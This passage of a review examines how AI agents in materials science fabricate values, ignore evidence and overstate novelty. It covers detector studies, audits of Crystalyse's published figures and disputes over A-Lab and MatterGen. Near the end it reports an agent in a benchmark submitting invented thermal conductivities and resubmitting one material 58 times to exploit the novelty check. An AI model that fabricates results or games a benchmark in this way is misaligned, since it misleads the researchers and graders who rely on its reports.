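The table illustrates the four classes of error with a made-up case in which a database returns a PBE band gap of 2.062 eV for anatase. The detection scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

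| Class | Example | Share of natural errors | F1, GPT-4o | F1, trained Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mismatch | The answer gives 3.2 eV as the database value | 14.2% | 55 | 93 |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds an unsupported claim about how the crystal behaves in sunlight | 29.8% | 69 | 96 |
| Undergeneration | The user asked for the gap and the functional, but the answer gives only the gap | 32.7% | 57 | 93 |
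| Missing tool | The agent offers to order a sample, although it has no tool for this | 23.3% | 59 | 95 |

Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, was trained on 37,135 examples from the same dataset, while GPT-4o had only instructions. Qwen3.5-2B's scores are therefore likely to be lower on errors from another source. GPT-4o's instructions also classed some invented facts as "missing tool", a label the dataset reserves for actions no tool can perform, so part of GPT-4o's shortfall may come from this difference in definitions. The judges of the natural answers used a similarly broad definition, which makes the 23.3% figure unreliable.

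Answer mismatches made up only about 3% of natural answers and are the easiest errors for a provenance check to catch, so a trained detector would be most useful for omissions and unsupported claims in words. The rates probably don't apply to leading models, since Claude Opus 4.5 reported its tools' values faithfully in the 3D-printing tests.

### Evidence that agents never use

An agent can report its results accurately and still draw a conclusion that contradicts them. The largest study of this problem is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). It used a test system called Corral to record more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight domains. Some tasks followed a known workflow, such as simulating a melting crystal or building a surface for catalysis. Others, such as identifying a molecule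 from its spectra, required the agent to form and test hypotheses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a sample of the traces (full records of runs). It read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and marked the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and commitments. It then linked them, for example from a test result to the hypothesis it informed. If a piece of evidence had no link to any later step, a program counted the trace as one in which the agent ignored evidence. This happened in 68% of traces overall, 60% of those from hypothesis-driven tasks and 82% of those from workflow tasks.

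One agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting it. Another agent noticed that its proposed molecule should give a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three, and submitted the molecule anyway.

The 68% figure probably overstates how often agents disregard something important, because a single unused reply is enough for a trace to count. The labelling rules treat every tool reply as evidence, even a confirmation that a file has been copied. Workflow tasks produce many routine replies, which may explain why the rate was highest there, although the agents often succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful model overall, yet it left evidence unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. (Another passage in the paper gives 88% for Claude.)

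The labelling method could also miss links. Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, and each missing link can cause evidence the agent used to be counted as ignored. A result that the agent used more than 20 messages later could go unlinked, because the two messages would never appear in the same window.

Three experts reviewed Claude's labels on 25 traces and accepted 95.7% of the labels. With so few rejections, the experts would have agreed with each other most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.067 between the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A different correction, designed for such lopsided data, gave 0.853. The experts rarely rejected a label, but there is little evidence that they could agree on which ones were wrong.

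### Whether better software around the model can help

A scaffold is the software that formats a model's prompts and passes on its tool calls. Ríos-García and colleagues tested two. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as ordinary text. The other uses structured tool calls, which the model's programming interface reads directly. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. They conclude that better scaffolding alone cannot repair the failures and that developers will have to change how they train models.

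This is compatible with the finding by Lee and colleagues that switching tools on reduced fabrication, because the two studies measured different things. In Corral, every agent had the same tools for a given task, and the scaffolds differed only in how the model expressed its calls. The 68% figure is the share of traces with unused results, whether or not the agent invented anything. Tools can therefore reduce fabrication even if agents still use evidence poorly.

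Corral's results also show that the scaffold can greatly affect a particular model's performance. GPT-OSS-120B failed every surface-building run with ReAct and succeeded in every one with structured calls. On the easier set of spectra, Claude did better with ReAct, scoring 0.42 against 0.25. The statistical analysis gives each scaffold one average effect for all models, so a gain for one model can cancel a loss for another.

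The scaffold also affected fabrication. Two experts read 773 traces from GPT-4o and Claude and marked fabricated or unjustified statements. They marked 139 in GPT-4o's ReAct runs and 28 in its runs with structured calls, although the total number of marks of all kinds was almost the same for both. Claude had 53 with ReAct and 48 with structured calls.

An experiment in which agents started partway through an earlier successful run gives the researchers' claim better support. One or two good steps were enough to improve results when the task was to train a model that predicts formation energies, but agents identifying molecules or ions improved only if they received nearly the whole run.

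But a scaffold can do more than supply good examples. For instance, it could block an answer until the agent has addressed every test result, a rule the experiment did not test. Meng and colleagues found that FermiLink did significantly better than Codex alone, using the same underlying model, on five of 21 chemistry tasks. The gains came mainly on tasks that needed several packages or package-specific details, or where FermiLink could replot a figure from published data instead of simulating it.

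### How one error affects later steps

In one demonstration, the agent built by Lee and colleagues found five polymorphs of gallium nitride and chose the most stable. It then replaced a gallium atom with aluminium, relaxed the structure, and calculated its diffraction pattern, band gap and stiffness. If it had chosen the wrong polymorph, the tools would still have calculated every later value, but for the wrong crystal.

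In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how often correcting a false claim leads a failed run to the right answer. They gave the model Intern-S1-Pro 346 questions about proteins, and it failed on 141. A second agent checked the claims in each failed run against the literature and the web. A third agent replaced selected false claims with corrections, and the original agent continued from that point, with everything before it unchanged. If the new final answer was right, the researchers treated the corrected claims as the cause of the failure.

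This repaired 65 of the 141 runs (46%). It worked for 33 of 68 mapping errors (49%), in which the agent had the right evidence but connected it to the wrong answer, and for 13 of 36 factual errors (36%). Feng and colleagues suggest that factual errors are harder to repair because later steps build on them, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

The 46% may also overstate how many failures the false claims caused. The agent generated the later steps again, so it could have reached the right answer by luck, and the researchers could try several sets of corrections on each run. Restarting the same runs without corrections would show how many recover anyway, but the main text describes no such control.

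For a larger test of ten models, Feng and colleagues weighted each false claim by how well connected its subject was in a map of biomedical concepts. The weight is

w = 1 + ln(1 + d),

where d is the number of links to other concepts. A false claim about a concept with 100 links counts about 5.6 times as much as one about a concept with none. The formula assumes that errors about well-connected concepts spread further, and the repair experiment does not confirm this. Errors about the common concepts were easier to repair than errors about rare ones.

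Final accuracy was only weakly related to the severity of intermediate errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both answered about 59% of the protein questions correctly, but their weighted severity scores were 0.362 and 0.268 respectively (lower is better). An agent can therefore reach the right answer despite making false intermediate claims, which could mislead anyone who reuses its notes.

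Corral provides evidence of spreading errors and includes a control. Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents partway through failed runs, on tasks where agents normally succeeded 20% to 80% of the time. When agents inherited nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less on identifying molecules and ions but stayed at 40% or more on predicting formation energies. These agents had few steps left to recover, but the difference between tasks suggests that mistakes are harder to undo when each conclusion depends on the last.

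Errors can also arise between agents that work together. Chethan found that agents on a separate multi-agent platform could use different names for the same station and that nothing kept them on the same version of the ontology. Materials agents could likewise disagree if they query different releases of a database.

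## Audits of published candidates that passed the tools

An error that survives every step of a run can end up in print. *Crystalyse* reports the results of three design tasks, on oxides, batteries and solar cells, and of a few simple tests of the tools. At least one of the published values is impossible, and others don't mean what the paper says they mean. The checks below are not in the paper, but most need only a table of atomic masses.

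### Battery capacities

In the battery task, the user asked for a new cathode for a sodium-ion battery, with its capacity and voltage. Charging the battery pulls sodium ions out of the cathode, and each ion that leaves sends one electron round the circuit. If n ions leave each formula unit, the earlier capacity formula becomes

C = 26,801 × n / M,

where M is again the mass of one mole in grams.

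The agent's rigorous mode reported a capacity of 298 mAh/g at 2.8 V for Na₃NiMnFeO₆. One mole weighs 334.4 g, so each sodium ion contributes 80.1 mAh/g and the three in the formula give 240 mAh/g. Reaching 298 mAh/g would take 3.7 sodium ions, so the crystal would have to absorb extra sodium from the other electrode, which the paper doesn't propose. The reported energy density of about 835 Wh/kg is 298 multiplied by 2.8, so it contains the same error.

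Dividing the formula by three gives NaNi₁⸝₃Mn₁⸝₃Fe₁⸝₃O₂, which battery makers already use. It usually stores around 130 mAh/g, because this type of layered crystal breaks down if it loses all its sodium.

The creative mode reported 193 mAh/g at 3.7 V for Na₃V₂(PO₄)₂F₃. One mole weighs 417.8 g, so three sodium ions per formula unit give 192 mAh/g and two give 128. The agent apparently counted all three, but batteries normally use two because removing the third requires a voltage that most electrolytes can't withstand. Researchers have also studied this cathode for more than twenty years, so it isn't new.

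An announcement for *Crystalyse* says that the system computes both values and that it requires every number to trace back to a tool. The paper makes a weaker claim, because the system's render gate can't yet trace derived values like these. The 3.7 V is harder to assess because calculating a voltage requires the energies of the crystal with and without its sodium, and the main text doesn't say whether the agent calculated both. The agent could have remembered a typical value instead.

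### A band gap without a tool

In the solar-cell task, the user wanted a lead-free material for indoor light. The agent worked out that the band gap should be between 1.9 and 2.1 eV, suggested Cs₂AgBiBr₆, and gave its gap as 1.95 eV. None of the paper's tools calculates band gaps, and the developers write that electronic properties would require additional models.

The value is accurate. Chemists published a measured gap of 1.95 eV for this compound in 2016, so the agent probably reproduced it from its training data, and a standard DFT calculation would probably have been further off. But the agent's creative mode also predicted gaps for five candidates, and readers can't tell which of those came from training data and which were invented.

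### A compound 7 meV below the hull

The adaptive mode's best battery candidate was Na₄Mn₂Si₂O₈, 7 meV per atom below the hull. The paper calls it "a thermodynamically stable phase beyond known materials". Halving the formula gives Na₂MnSiO₄, which chemists had already made and tested as a sodium-ion cathode in the 2010s. The agent may have found a new crystal structure for it, but the main text doesn't describe the structure.

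The energy came from the force field MACE-MP-0, whose typical error is much larger than 7 meV. The uncertainty stated in Crystalyse's documentation is ±45 meV per atom, more than six times that margin. MACE-MP-0 has an average error of about 60 meV per atom on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark presented by Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*.

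If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 45 meV, a compound calculated to lie 7 meV below the hull has about a 44% chance of lying above it. The real chance is probably higher, because choosing the lowest energy from many structures tends to favor those whose energy the force field has underestimated. The agent could have regenerated the known structure of Na₂MnSiO₄ and obtained an energy slightly below the DFT value in the reference data. A DFT calculation on the candidate would be a much better test.

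All such models have this problem. According to an earlier version of the Materials Project's benchmark, *Matbench Discovery*, even a model with a small average error can wrongly label many compounds as stable, because most materials lie close to the hull. The best models still found stable crystals up to five times as often as random selection, so they are useful for deciding which candidates to calculate properly.

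### Which errors a provenance check can catch

Crystalyse's formation energy of −7.96 eV per atom for diamond should have been near zero and was probably calculated relative to isolated atoms. The same mix-up appears in the sample output on the software's download page, *CrystaLyse.AI*, which lists a formation energy of −2.542 eV per atom for CsPbI₃. Standard thermochemical tables give about −1.1 eV per atom for the equivalent mixture of CsI and PbI₂, or about −2.3 eV relative to isolated atoms. The sample output also labels CsGeI₃ the "most stable" of five compounds because its energy is lowest, but this comparison works only between structures of the same composition.

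| Published value | Type of error | Can a provenance check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 298 mAh/g for Na₃NiMnFeO₆ | Fabrication or faulty arithmetic | It flags the value, but also flags correct capacities |
| 193 mAh/g for Na₃V₂(PO₄)₂F₃ | Misattribution: a theoretical maximum given as the expected capacity | As above |
| Band gap of 1.95 eV for Cs₂AgBiBr₆ | Probably recalled correctly, but not grounded | Yes |
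| Formation energy of −7.96 eV per atom for diamond | Misattribution | No |
| Na₄Mn₂Si₂O₈ at 7 meV per atom below the hull | Possibly an inherited error | No |

The developers designed the check for values that no tool produced, such as the band gap, but in logging mode it would have let the value through. The other errors would need checks based on chemistry. For example, a short program could count the sodium atoms in a formula and reject any capacity higher than those atoms allow. Another could block a claim that a compound is stable when its stability margin is smaller than the force field's error.

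### Ordered predictions and disordered crystals

Materials scientists were arguing over computed claims before agents like Crystalyse appeared. The best-known disputes concern three projects from 2023 to 2025. The disputed crystals came from specialised neural networks and DFT databases, not from a language model inventing an answer. These disputes show how a claim can be misleading even when a calculation supports it.

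Most of the arguments concern disorder. In many crystals, two elements share the same set of positions at random. In a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms are scattered over the same sites. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom in each position, so databases contain ordered versions of such crystals. An ordered version can look like a new compound even when the disordered one has been in the literature for decades.

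X-ray diffraction can often distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one, because ordering usually adds extra lines to the pattern. But these lines may be too faint to see if the elements have similar numbers of electrons.

In 2023, a team at Berkeley reported that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials, out of 58 targets, in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software analyzed the diffraction patterns to determine whether each target had formed.

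In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the products, plus two more that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In other cases, known compounds or mixtures of them explained the diffraction pattern better than the target did. Leeman and colleagues argued that a search for new materials has to test those alternatives too, because a good fit to the expected structure doesn't rule them out. They also praised the robotics and the software's choice of synthesis routes.

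In the A-Lab team's 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the successes and found the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this analysis.

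The two sides' counts differ partly because the correction counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a different, usually known, material. The two sides also disagree about what some of the samples contain. The correction supports the claim that the laboratory could make many of its targets without human help, but it withdraws the claim that made the work famous. In the terms used for agents, that claim was a misattribution, because it presented a fact about a database as a fact about chemistry.

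Some of the evidence for the A-Lab's targets came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023 and classified about 380,000 as stable. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises a critique by the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that the candidates were novel, credible and useful at once. Leeman and colleagues noticed ordered versions of disordered compounds in GNoME too, but they checked only a small fraction of the database and didn't estimate how common the problem was.

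These criticisms don't show that GNoME's energies are wrong. The low energy calculated for an ordered crystal can be correct even if the crystal that forms in a furnace is disordered. But low energy and absence from the database aren't enough evidence that a crystal is a new material.

Microsoft's *MatterGen* model generates crystals with requested properties. In 2025 its developers requested a bulk modulus of 200 GPa, chose TaCr₂O₆ from the results and had collaborators in Shenzhen make it. The sample's measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa. Microsoft disclosed that the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered, but still called the material novel.

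Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, compared the MatterGen candidate with a disordered tantalum–chromium oxide that chemists first described in 1971. The two have the same crystal structure, and the edges of their unit cells differ in length by less than 1%. They looked different partly because researchers had described the structure in different orientations. The older compound was also in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty.

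The remaining difference was the composition. The known compound has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, whereas the new one was supposed to have twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt found that the original analysis had set atomic vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. With realistic vibrations, the fit improved and the estimate for the metal atoms was 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, slightly closer to the known compound than to the predicted one.

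The new fit also raised the share of leftover chromium oxide in the sample from 2% to 10% by weight. Together, the new fit's figures give about 1.8 chromium atoms per tantalum atom in the whole sample, close to the intended ratio of 2, so the missing chromium seems to have ended up in the impurity. Juelsholt cautions that the composition could still be inaccurate because the developers didn't fully describe the instrument, and recommends measuring the sample again.

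MatterGen's developers can fairly say that nobody had reported their exact composition before, and chemists disagree about whether a new ratio in a known mixture counts as a new material. But the known compound's bulk modulus is 181 GPa, which is closer to the requested 200 GPa than that of the material they presented as new.

Juelsholt was able to make this criticism because Microsoft had published its data and code, and commends the team for doing so. Microsoft had also written a novelty check meant to recognise disordered versions of a crystal. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions, apart from some iron oxides that the developers had themselves identified as probably disordered. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) concludes that the difficulty is recognising when an ordered prediction only approximates a known disordered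 material.

### How often predicted compounds form

These disputes concern a few hand-picked successes, so they don't give a general success rate. *From prediction to realization* contrasts the millions of structures that AI had predicted to be stable with the several hundred that laboratories had made. Nobody has tried to make most of the rest, so this comparison doesn't give a failure rate.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. To try to make each one, they melted its elements together in an electric arc, then examined the product by X-ray diffraction.

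| Result | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted lowest-energy structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the right composition | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other phases | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, products not identified | 4 |

Eight of the 34 therefore formed as ordered compounds. Later literature searches showed that chemists had already reported three of the eight. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new by a strict standard. For three of the ten compounds in the disordered group, X-ray diffraction could not rule out the predicted structure. In two of these, the atoms whose ordering is uncertain are iron and cobalt, and ordering them would produce extra diffraction lines at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest line.

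A failure in this experiment doesn't prove that a compound is impossible to make, since another method or a lower temperature might work. The researchers also chose compounds that suited arc melting and contained elements they had in stock. Results vary widely between chemical families. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one project that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 predicted sulfides and selenides.

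The experiment also shows that an agent relying on a single database can report a value accurately and still reach a conclusion that another database contradicts. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. The energy of ScPd₂Au relative to competing phases was −5 meV per atom in one database, 6 in another and 2,078 in the Materials Project.

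The Materials Project's "theoretical" label is also an unreliable sign of novelty. YSnCu carries that label even though it has an entry in the ICSD. An agent that relies on the label would announce a known compound as a discovery. The researchers themselves found the earlier reports of all three known compounds only in a later, more thorough search.

Three simple filters would have narrowed the compounds to eleven, including all eight successes. These eleven lay below the hull in the database OQMD, had less than a 20% chance of disorder as predicted by a model, and had atoms that calculations showed would not spontaneously shift to another arrangement. However, the researchers identified this combination of filters after seeing the results, so it will probably do less well on new compounds. The successes lay a median of about 25 meV per atom below the OQMD hull, a wider margin than the 7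 meV for Crystalyse's battery material.

### Designing a material and working out how to make it

Agents now run searches of this kind on their own. In August 2026 Discovered Materials, a company that develops materials for the semiconductor industry, published *Material Discovery Bench*, which tests whether a model can find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Such materials could help cool stacks of computer chips. A candidate must reach minimum values for thermal conductivity and stiffness, stay below a maximum dielectric constant, and be dynamically stable, meaning that small displacements of its atoms don't make the structure collapse.

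All seven models found candidates that met these criteria in calculations. The average per run ranged from 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 4.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The criteria, as listed, set no limit on energy above hull. A dynamically stable crystal can still lie far above the hull, so some of these candidates may be much harder to make than the word "discovered" suggests.

Each model also had to write a recipe for making its material as a thin film. Thin-film experts wrote the grading criteria, and a language model applied them after the experts had reviewed and calibrated its grading. The company gives detailed verdicts for four of the models.

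| Model | Computational finds per run | Recipe critically flawed | Could try, unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 | 20 | 0 |

Only one of these 510 recipes was plausible, and 91% were critically flawed. The other three models produced no plausible recipes. Most recipes gave no reasonable way to form the intended crystal structure. These judgments are about untested recipes, so they don't show how many of the materials a skilled chemist could make by another route. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap between the two scores is large enough that somewhat harsh marking is unlikely to explain it.

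Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, suggest reasons for such a gap. A DFT calculation takes hours and measures stability only indirectly, while a synthesis can take months and its result needs interpretation. An agent therefore gets far more feedback on its designs than on its synthesis recipes. Journals rarely publish failed syntheses, and much practical laboratory knowledge is never written down, so models have little to learn from. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failures chose conditions for making new vanadium compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did.

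In the benchmark, a model with working tools also fabricated values. In one run, Claude Fable 5 made 15 consecutive submissions with invented thermal conductivities, although the instructions asked only for "measured" values, meaning ones calculated during the run. The model's own table listed one carbon–hydrogen material at 660 W/m·K and marked the value "never measured". The number was plausible because it was close to the calculated values for the related materials listed on either side, 684 and 658. A provenance check could have caught it, and the grader recalculates thermal properties anyway.

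This case doesn't fit the prediction that models fabricate mainly when a tool is missing or returns nothing. The model could have run the calculation and apparently skipped it to submit more candidates. In an earlier run, it submitted the same material 58 times using larger and larger repeating cells to describe it, which the benchmark's novelty check treated as different crystals. MatterGen's novelty check also failed to recognize a known crystal that was described differently, but there is no sign that its developers or their model exploited the weakness.

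It is still uncertain whether any of this produces useful materials. Ji (2026), in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗？*, reports that the Nobel laureate Konstantin Novoselov sees no major breakthrough from five or six years of AI materials discovery. The same article quotes a more positive Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University, who says that developing an alloy may now take six months to three years instead of twenty. Discovered Materials is trying to make the one candidate with a plausible recipe, but its benchmark page gives no laboratory result.
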